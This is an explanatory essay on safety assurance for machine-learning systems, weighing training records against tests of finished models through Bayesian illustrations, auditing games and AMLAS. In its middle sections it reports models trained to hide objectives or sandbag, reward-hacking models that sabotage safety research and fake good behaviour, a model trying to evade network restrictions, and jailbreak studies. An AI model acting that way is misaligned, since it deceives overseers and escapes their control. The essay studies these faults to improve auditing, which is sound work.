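Evidence about how a maker built a robot can reduce the amount of testing needed. To illustrate by how much, using invented numbers, suppose the robot guide is either sound and never fails, or faulty and fails on each crossing with probability p = 1/100,000. Before the test, an assessor gives some probability that it is sound, called the prior. A sound robot always completes n crossings without failing, while a faulty one does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ. By Bayes' rule, n crossings without a failure therefore multiply the odds that the robot is sound by about eⁿᵖ.

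After 100,000 clean crossings, np equals 1 and the odds have grown by a factor of about 2.7. An assessor who started with even odds now has odds of about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. One who started with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, now has odds of about 24 to 1.

| Probability of a sound robot before the test | After 100,000 clean crossings | After 300,000 clean crossings |
|---|---|---|
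| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first assessor needs about 220,000 more clean crossings to multiply the odds by nine and catch up with the second, so the better prior saves that much testing. Similarly, an assessor who finds something alarming in the development record and drops from 0.5 to 0.1 needs about 220,000 more clean crossings to get back to 0.5.

The prior matters more when failures are rarer. If a faulty robot fails only once in a million crossings, 100,000 clean crossings raise a prior probability of 0.5 that the robot is sound to only 0.52. Raising it to 0.9 would take 2.2 million clean crossings. Process evidence is therefore most valuable where tests are weakest. But this does not show that any particular development record justifies a prior of 0.9, and an assessor who adopts that figure without good grounds has in effect skipped the testing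 needed to reach it.

The best evidence would be a track record. If a maker had built 50 robots by the same method and 45 of them had shown no dangerous fault in years of heavy use, 0.9 would be a fair starting estimate of the probability that the next one has no dangerous fault. Few makers have such a record, and those that do have usually changed their methods since. Without a relevant record, the assessor has to rely on understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby take this view of conventional critical systems, and say that engineers who have thoroughly traced and analysed a system may judge that it has a 95 per cent chance of containing no faults.

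An assessor can use such a judgement in a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the probability that the system is free of faults. The calculation assumes that if there is a fault, the system fails at whatever rate makes the prediction worst. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that with no prior information, n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n hours without failure. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, another 10n hours become likely.

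If the prior probability that the robot guide has no fault is 0.9, then after 100,000 clean crossings there is at least a 93 per cent chance that the next million will also be clean. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 400,000 crossings. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have shown up in the test, and one that caused them less often would often stay hidden during the next million crossings too. If the prior is only 0.5, the chance of a clean next million is at least 60 per cent.

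Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, in which makers spread the burden of proof over time. In its first year, a fleet of 50 robot guides would make about 365,000 crossings. If the makers were already highly confident in the robots, a failure-free test about a tenth as long would be enough to begin, and the same fleet could complete it in five weeks. A first year without a failure would then support a larger fleet in the second. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objected to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and pointed out that early users run the greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face more risk but consider the practice ethical so long as the initial risk is already tolerable. Bootstrapping also assumes that future operation will resemble past operation, so a software update can interrupt it.

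### The dispute over process evidence in ordinary software

All of this assumes that a good process makes faults less likely, which software engineers have disputed. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked whether there was evidence that risk falls as the levels in the standards rise. Habli and colleagues quote his answer, that the evidence does not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software that fails less often. He wrote that "at minimum the assumption seems questionable," but did not regard his assessment as conclusive. Habli and colleagues also cite Redmill, who described the processes that IEC 61508 prescribes for each level as the result of value judgements.

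Evidence on this question is hard to get. If the standards work, software for the highest levels seldom fails, so researchers have few failures to count. It also does different jobs from software for the lower levels, which makes their failure rates hard to compare. McDermid's finding is therefore a good reason not to treat a level as a measured failure rate, but a weaker reason to think that reviews and independent testing have no effect.

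McDermid proposed relying more on evidence about the product, which is also what Wassyng and colleagues wanted when they compared software with baby walkers. But he concluded that neither kind of evidence can readily show that software makers have reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable, as British safety law requires. To judge whether further work is worth its cost, a maker has to know how much risk the work would remove.

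*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, recommends that developers make an explicit case that their software is dependable, and that outsiders be able to review this case for at most a tenth of what it cost to construct. The committee held that testing alone is usually insufficient, so the case should combine testing with analysis. It also thought the case would inevitably rely in part on evidence about the development process, even though it had little faith in the existing certification schemes that require such evidence. It described the schemes' record as mixed, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

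Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between a well-run process and a low failure rate, since good tools and careful people do not guarantee a safe function. In their scheme, the safety case begins with the product and argues that each safety function works. Process evidence then supports each piece of evidence in that argument. If the case relies on tests, for example, it should also show that the testers were independent of the designers, covered every safety requirement and tested the final version.

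Here the process evidence is about how someone tested the robot, and it makes the test result believable, whereas in the Bayesian illustration it was about how the maker built the robot, and it raised the prior. Even the strictest advocate of product testing needs evidence about how the tests were run. A report of 300,000 clean crossings is weak evidence of safety if the maker chose quiet streets, or restarted the count after each failure and reported only the last run.

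Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, later wrote that software standards had still not reached a consensus, and favoured combining the experience they contain with an explicit assurance case. That seems the right lesson from the dispute, because it leaves the weight of process evidence to be argued in each case. The argument is easiest to make when the process produces something an assessor can check, such as code in which every line is linked to a requirement.

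### What does not carry over to learned behaviour

A learned policy has no such code. In the robot guide that learned by reinforcement learning, no line compares a vehicle's distance with its speed. The program that runs the neural network is short and traceable, but it would be the same if the robot had learned to walk into traffic, because the behaviour depends on the network's settings. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* explains that such a model often has millions of settings and that different groups become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single setting on the result. An assessor therefore cannot identify which part of the network implements the ten-second requirement, or find a part that serves no requirement.

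Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, makes the same point about IEC 61508, whose techniques do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory replace them, but he calls its use for safety software controversial. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, attributes the problem partly to the traditional reliance on proving that a system behaves deterministically and stays safe throughout its operation. A frozen network can be deterministic, but the assessor still lacks a way to show that its fixed responses are safe in situations that nobody has tried.

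An assessor who cannot read and analyse the code loses the strongest product evidence apart from tests, and the main ground for a high prior. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the understanding behind their figure of 95 per cent is out of reach for learned components. The assessor of a learned robot guide, in the illustration, therefore starts with a lower prior and needs more crossings or some other evidence to make up the difference. Evidence about training might help, but it can't be assumed to carry the same weight as a traced and analysed program. Its advocates have to show that it predicts fewer faults, and McDermid found that evidence of this kind was lacking for ordinary software.

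*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* draws the opposite conclusion and proposes to certify the model as a black box, from its performance alone, much as engineers qualify hardware. It would have the maker keep many records of training, but it argues that the finished model and the certification test data are enough to verify the model. This can work for the paper's own example, a system that detects runways for a landing aircraft. That system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches because other systems check its output, and by the 3/p rule about 30,000 approaches without a failure would confirm that rate. A function that may fail only once in a billion approaches would need about 3 billion, which is too many to be practical.

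Even under this proposal, the maker has to show from the training record that none of the certification test images were used in developing the model, since a model can do well on familiar images and badly on new ones. Conventional software does not have this problem, because an author who has seen the test questions can use them to improve the program's results only by writing the answers into the code, where a reader could find them.

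Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with conventional guards, which are simpler systems that check its actions and step in when necessary. Milo's filter with fixed rules is one such guard. For the robot guide, a radar with a conventional program could veto any step into the road while something is approaching. The veto would then need the high reliability, and the learned policy could fail often enough for tests to measure its failure rate, but still rarely enough to be useful.

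Guards also have limits. One that reacts to every approaching bicycle would keep the user waiting at the kerb, and one that uses a learned network to recognise vehicles reintroduces the problem it was meant to solve. If the policy makes a dangerous decision on one crossing in 1,000 and the guard misses one dangerous decision in 1,000, together they fail once in a million crossings, but only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence even for programs written by separate teams, and thought experiments could not confirm it at very low failure rates. Heavy rain, for example, could interfere with the policy's camera and the guard's radar on the same crossing. An assessor who suspects this can test both in the rain and check how much rain the policy's training included.

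## What tests on a finished model miss and the training record shows

McDermid could not settle whether a more demanding process leaves ordinary software with fewer faults. Researchers can study the matter more directly in learning systems by training models in known ways, testing the finished models, and checking whether an assessor who knew about the training would have judged them differently. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, or language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to write text. Training adjusts the settings that produce their behaviour, as it does for the robot guide's policy. None of the experiments involved crossing a street, so they show what kinds of fault a test can miss but not how common such faults are in robots.

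### Identical training, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices in training, such as the network's starting settings. On the standard test, the models identified about 75.9 per cent of the pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated ones.

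The researchers call the cause underspecification. Many settings do equally well on the training data and the standard test, and the training run ends at one of them more or less by chance.

The same problem appeared in a medical application. Ten models learned to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, and again they differed only in random starting settings, this time in the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The ten models' scores varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Two of the models gave about equally reliable probabilities of disease for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. A clinic choosing between these two models by their standard scores could not have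 known this.

The training record lists the four cameras, so an assessor who read it would know to test any other camera the clinic uses. But the record does not show which of the ten models will work with that camera, because all ten have the same record apart from the seed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend an explicit test for each required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. Similarly, if the robot guide's record contains only dry streets, the assessor knows to test the robot in the rain, but only that test can show how this particular robot behaves.

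*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for safety training, which teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the refusal. The researchers started with 75 models, from three separate training runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

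The correlation between two models' failure rates, corrected for sampling noise, averaged 0.984 when the models came from the same original run and differed only in their safety training. It was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, not much higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text.

Even repeating a run with the same seed, which fixes the starting settings and the order of the data, did not reproduce the model. The researchers repeated one run twice, and the two new models and the original correlated at only 0.844 on average. They attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in the graphics processors' calculations. An assessor therefore can't count on rebuilding a model from even a complete record and studying the copy instead.

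The record does show whether a new version is an adjusted copy of the old one or comes from a fresh run, which helps an assessor decide how far old test results still apply. In the experiment, the same one of 91 attack templates was the most effective against both models in 67 per cent of pairs that shared an original run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same text. If the maker of the robot guide retrains it from scratch on the same data, the maker could easily describe the result as a minor update. The new robot might get the same overall score in its street tests but fail at different crossings.

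The training text had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. It accounted for about half of the variation in the overall failure rate, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 12 to 70 per cent. Chang and colleagues only tested models with up to a billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for larger ones. The random seed can also affect the overall rate. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model trained further on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

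### Searching a model for a planted fault

The differences between these models arose by chance, but in an auditing game one team deliberately trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a game with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. A game with four teams and one model is too small to show which tools or kind of access an auditor needs.

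*AuditBench* makes such comparisons possible by replacing the human teams with a program. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and made-up citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it or through invented reports that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. A second language model, acting as the auditor, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

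The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary questioning. The best additional tool, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for inspecting the inside of the network did less well, and on the most difficult models they reduced the success rate. These results support the view that a good tester can learn a great deal from a model's answers. But the auditor never saw the training data, so the experiment does not measure what the training record would have added.

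The success rate depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit with these success rates finds nothing. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a fault falls to 33 per cent for the easiest kind of model, but only to 44 per cent for the hardest. The audit report would read the same in both cases, so the assessor needs to know how the maker trained the model to judge how reassuring the result is.

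One of the auditor's successes also shows that tests on a finished model can, in effect, recover part of its training data. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this. One tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. The auditor followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

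An assessor with the training record would not have needed the tool. For the models that learned from conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behaviour, so someone who read ten at random would have only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing no demonstration.

The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a more difficult game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It used five models, two trained to conceal some of their abilities in tests and three that were harmless. After 160 hours of work, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the concealing models and judged all three harmless ones to be concealing abilities. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five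 harmless.

Further training with a single correct example restored the full abilities of both concealing models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it did not reliably distinguish them from the concealing ones. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible concealment before a test, but they are more cautious about using it for detection. Evaluators could have identified the two concealing models sooner from an honest training record, which would have included the training that taught them to underperform. However, a developer who plants such a fault on purpose could also falsify the record.

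### Data that looks harmless

Reading the training data does not always reveal a fault. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instructed one language model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The data did not mention cats. When they trained a second model on these numbers, it sometimes took on the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering with cat puns.

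A tester could easily find this fault in the finished student, but only by thinking to ask about animals. An assessor who read the numbers would find no sign of it. The training record helps only if it shows where the numbers came from, because the assessor then knows to examine the teacher and to test the student for the teacher's traits.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. According to the 2026 paper, it is an artefact of LoRA, a method of further training that leaves a model's original settings unchanged and adjusts a small number of additional ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains those results. If the paper is right, an assessor would want to know which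 training method the developer used as well as where the data came from.

The title of *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) points to the related risk that a model can learn bad behaviour even from examples of good behaviour. An assessor who finds nothing wrong with the data therefore still has to test the model.

### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which reward hacking led to much wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Researchers call this misalignment because the model acts against its makers' aims.

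Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model and recorded when the change happened. They used 103 programming problems whose automatic checks were wrong, so a model could earn the reward only by cheating. The training instructions included hints about how to cheat. Over 24 training steps, they measured how often the model cheated and how it behaved in unrelated situations, including one where it could gain influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

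Tests on the finished model detected the misalignment without the training record. But an assessor who looked only at programming scores could have drawn the wrong conclusion, because high scores on those problems came from cheating. Someone who followed the training would have seen the cheating start and known to test for other misbehaviour. Saved checkpoints can also help to find the cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026), an open testbed for studying reward hacking, points out that earlier experiments had not established whether cheating begins during reinforcement learning or is already latent from earlier training. An assessor with a checkpoint from each stage can test each one for cheating.

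The training instructions also made a large difference. When they described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a separate replication with other models, so an assessor should not treat such an instruction in the record as proof that a model is safe.

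Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and kept to it when challenged. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

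In this experiment, both the early tests and the training record could have misled an assessor. The tests before reinforcement learning were mostly reassuring, although one found some misalignment, and they did not predict the effects of further training. The training record included a sensible precaution that made the model worse, which only tests after the final stage of training revealed.

### Whether the reward depended on the model's reasoning

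Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Testers read it to see, for example, whether a model intends to cheat. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that it may be fragile under different training procedures and data. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, and a model could learn to cheat without writing down its intention to do so. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is then weaker evidence that the model won't cheat.

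Anthropic disclosed such a problem in 2026. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises the disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training.

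A simple check of the training would have established that this had happened, but no test of the finished model could have. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of inputs were affected, a sample of that size would miss the error only about once in 4,000 attempts. It would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. Under the 3/p rule, at least 30,000 samples would be needed to be 95 per cent sure of finding one case.

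It is less clear how much damage the error did. One test measured how often a model carries on with an attempt to undermine research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. In the cases where a model carried on, its reasoning disagreed with its output 65 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The exposed reasoning cannot explain this difference by itself, because the same error affected all three models.

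Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely heavily on the models' reasoning when it assessed their risks. The disclosure is a good reason to give less weight to one type of test result, but it is only weak evidence that the models are dangerous.

OpenAI found a similar error by scanning its earlier training runs with an automatic detector it had built. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. During part of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded the answers could also see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades. A measure of how well observers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly steady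 through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure.

The reviewer said these results removed about 80 per cent of the added concern the news had caused. The reviewer still saw about a 3 per cent chance that the models had learned not to mention worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power. If a model had mentioned such a goal in only one episode in a thousand, and the grader had marked it down only in those episodes, OpenAI's measurements might not have revealed the effect. In this case the training record revealed the problem, and tests then showed that a large effect was unlikely.

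Such disclosures have continued. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, has section headings on reasoning exposed to grading and on misaligned behaviour trained directly in a production run.

Training records can also reveal behaviour that is too rare for most tests to catch. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third party's notes on the system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. The model tried to get round restrictions on its network access in about one training episode in 2,000. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 6,000 similar tasks to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one attempt. A separate audit of the model's behaviour also found that it had this ability, so tests could detect the problem.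 The transcripts added an estimate of how often the model used the ability unprompted.

### Models built to fail, and faults that tests found

Critics can object that researchers deliberately created the faults in several of these models. They planted the behaviours in the auditing games, chose the cat-loving teacher and gave the programming models hints about how to cheat. Such experiments show that tests can miss a fault, but not how often ordinary developers produce one by accident.

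It is unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think the faults they planted may be easier to find, because narrow further training changes a small part of a network that analysts can pick out, while a fault from ordinary training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues suspect theirs may be harder, because the team that made the models was trying to defeat the testers and directly trained the models to hide their faults. They also say that one game with one team of testers is not enough to estimate detection rates.

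The objection does not apply to all of the evidence. D'Amour and colleagues used the kind of image classifiers and medical models that developers build for real use, and changed only the random seed. Anthropic and OpenAI made their grading errors by accident, while training models for release.

A more serious objection is that tests did find many of these faults once people knew what to look for. One question about animals exposes the cat obsession. Photographs from the fifth camera show how the retina models differ, and the scenario with the colleague helps to reveal that the models that cheated are misaligned. So it may seem that assessors need better tests rather than more records.

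Testing a finished model is difficult because someone has to think of the right test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditor could easily check a suspicion but struggled to arrive at the right one. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool for inspecting the network turned up a directly relevant clue, the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault.

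An example with invented numbers shows how a training record can help. Suppose an assessor can think of 300 conditions in which the robot guide might fail, it actually fails in one of them, and there is time to test 30. If the assessor chooses at random, the chance of testing the condition in which it fails is 10 per cent. If the record shows that 240 of the conditions were common in training, the assessor can choose all 30 from the other 60, which raises the chance to 50 per cent if the fault is among them. But if the robot fails in a condition that was common in training, those tests will miss the fault. Some tests should therefore cover the common conditions too.

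Neither testing a finished model nor examining its training record is guaranteed to find every flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant flaws that no test will find, in some cases even if the examiner has the model's parameters and training data.

### Whether an audit can rely on queries alone

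Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the network's settings and inner workings and train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer made the system, including its data, methods, documentation and internal test results.

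The first argument is that a system can receive far more different inputs than anyone could try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying flaw. Information about the training helps auditors guess better. For example, if the people who supplied the training data were not representative of the public, auditors know which social biases to test for. The same information helps them trace a fault to its source, which makes it easier to correct.

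Casper and colleagues review earlier work and do not compare audits of the same system with and without its training record, so they make a good case that the record can help but cannot say by how much. Their conclusion is milder than their title. They recommend deeper access when an audit is meant to provide a higher level of scrutiny, which allows for black-box audits where less is at stake.

When Google lobbied the European Union over its planned AI Act in 2021, it said that other methods, such as auditing inputs and outputs, would always be better than direct access to source code for verifying how an AI system performs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for learned models, because the source code reveals little about what a model has learned. But this reasoning does not apply to the training data.

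*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives better reasons for testing a system from the outside. Such tests provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and work for any type of model, and auditors can repeat them as often as they like. The paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Some of the experiments support the stronger position that assessors should judge only outcomes. Fifty classifiers with the same training record behaved differently. Anyone who read the record in *Shallow Beliefs* would have taken the documents for a precaution, but the model became worse. Records can also be too large to search reliably. When Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for security incidents, it first missed a set that contained a fourth incident, and it then widened the search to about 481 million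 transcripts.

The case for judging only outcomes depends on whether a test shows how the system will behave in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* considers this guaranteed, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the most advanced language models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Milo's policy, which works from a map of its surroundings, is much less likely to do so than a language model. An assessor could reasonably rely on outcomes for such a robot if the test streets resemble those where people will use it and the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure. Without the training record, however, the assessor has less information for choosing the test streets, as with the fifth camera.

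Assessors also need the training history to interpret some evidence from the finished system. The value of a language model's written reasoning as evidence depends on whether the reward was based on that reasoning, whereas a robot's completed crossing means the same thing however the robot was trained. An assessor who wants to use the model's reasoning therefore has to ask the developer how it trained the model.

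## How the training of a machine is assessed, step by step

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is the most detailed guide to what an assessor should ask the maker for when examining training. It divides the assurance work into six stages that run alongside development. In each stage the maker writes an argument and attaches the evidence for it, and together the arguments form a safety case for the learned part of the machine.

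### From a hazard to a requirement

AMLAS begins with scoping. The maker takes a hazard, such as the robot guide leading its user in front of a car, and decides how much the learned policy must do to prevent it. If a conventional radar guard can stop the robot from stepping into the road, the requirements for the policy can be less strict. The evidence at this stage is a description of the robot, the policy's role in it and the streets where people will use it, along with a list of the safety requirements the policy must meet.

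The next stage turns those requirements into something engineers can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The car's neural network draws boxes on a camera image, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For the robot guide, "do not cross in front of traffic" might become "step off the kerb only if no vehicle will reach the crossing within ten seconds".

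AMLAS always requires robustness as well, meaning that the model must keep working when its inputs differ somewhat from those in training, for example because the lens is dirty. The maker then checks that obeying the requirements would be safe, either by having experts review them or by simulating a robot that obeys them. This check is needed because a model can fully meet a requirement that is itself inadequate. The ten-second rule, for example, does not protect a user who needs 14 seconds to cross.

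### Data, learning, verification and deployment

AMLAS covers the data in the most detail, and calls for the maker to set requirements for four properties. Relevance means the data match the conditions of use, so images for the robot guide should come from a camera at the robot's height, not on the roof of a car. Completeness means the data cover the range of those conditions. Accuracy concerns errors in labels and measurements, and balance concerns how often each condition appears. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men's records made up 93.6 per cent of the records it learned from, although doctors would use it for women too.

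Checking the data for completeness mostly means counting. A program that has to read 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction must handle 16,856 combinations. A count might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but they expect the maker to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

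The maker also divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and test candidate models on the second. A separate team collects the third, the verification data, and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. This team doesn't share its findings with the developers, who could otherwise train the model to get a failing example right without fixing the general weakness behind it. The evidence from this stage includes the data requirements and their justification, a log of how the team collected and altered the data, and the results of the checks.

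During model learning, the developers log their main decisions, such as the type of model, its settings, the software they used and when they stopped training. They also record how each candidate model performed in their own tests. If a model often fails on images with bright sunlight, they may have to collect more such images, because they can't fix a neural network by editing a line of code.

The verification team then tests the chosen model on the hidden data and records how it kept those data hidden. It may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such proofs can be hard to relate to conditions on the street. For example, a proof that the model's answer for one image stays the same when each pixel changes only slightly gives little information about how the model will perform in rain.

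In the last stage, deployment, engineers install the model in the real robot, where the camera shakes with every step and the processor may be slower than the one in the laboratory. They test the whole robot in realistic scenarios and log the model's errors.

In the AMLAS argument, the verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and evidence about the data and the learning process supports confidence in that claim. Habli, who also worked on AMLAS, proposed a similar structure for ordinary software with colleagues. The AMLAS argument corresponds to the middle position in the dispute over training. Hawkins and colleagues say that good data cannot guarantee a model that meets its safety requirements. They claim only that the data must be good enough to make such a model possible.

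A practical objection to the method is the amount of documentation it requires. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake for cars and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. A maker under pressure could fill in 34 documents after the event, and an assessor could tick them off without learning anything about the brake. To guard against this, the assessor can pick entries at random and trace them back to the raw logs. Redwood Research thought this kind of check would probably have exposed the larger of Anthropic's grading errors. The assessor can also ask which test each document led to, since a data log that has never changed what anyone tested is probably just paperwork.

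### When the learner makes its own data

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, but the robot guide learned by reinforcement learning, in which the learner produces its data by acting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning by replacing the three data sets with three plans. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how practice runs start and end, and what the developers will record. The internal test plan sets out the developers' own tests. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.

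The four properties of good data now apply largely to the simulator. It has to reproduce real physics, cover the places and conditions where people will use the machine, and give the policy the kind of sensor readings it will get in use. Training also has to repeat difficult situations often enough. The reward goes into the development log because a later assessor may need it to recognise reward hacking.

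Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without running out of energy, limit its time in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle.

| Test | Missions that reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 steps | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
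| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random missions but failed to meet two of its three requirements in the targeted missions, which started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans. The targeted missions show the value of having separate verifiers who look for failures.

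With 1,000 missions, the margin of error on a success rate of 60.2 per cent is about three percentage points, so the developers' test did not establish that the true rate was at least 60 per cent. The margin for the 250 targeted missions is about six points, so chance could also explain the shortfall there. The handling of the unsafe zones is more worrying, because the requirement limits the time spent in them on any mission to 20 steps, but the team compared that limit with an average. Many missions could have gone well over the limit even though the average was 15.5 steps.

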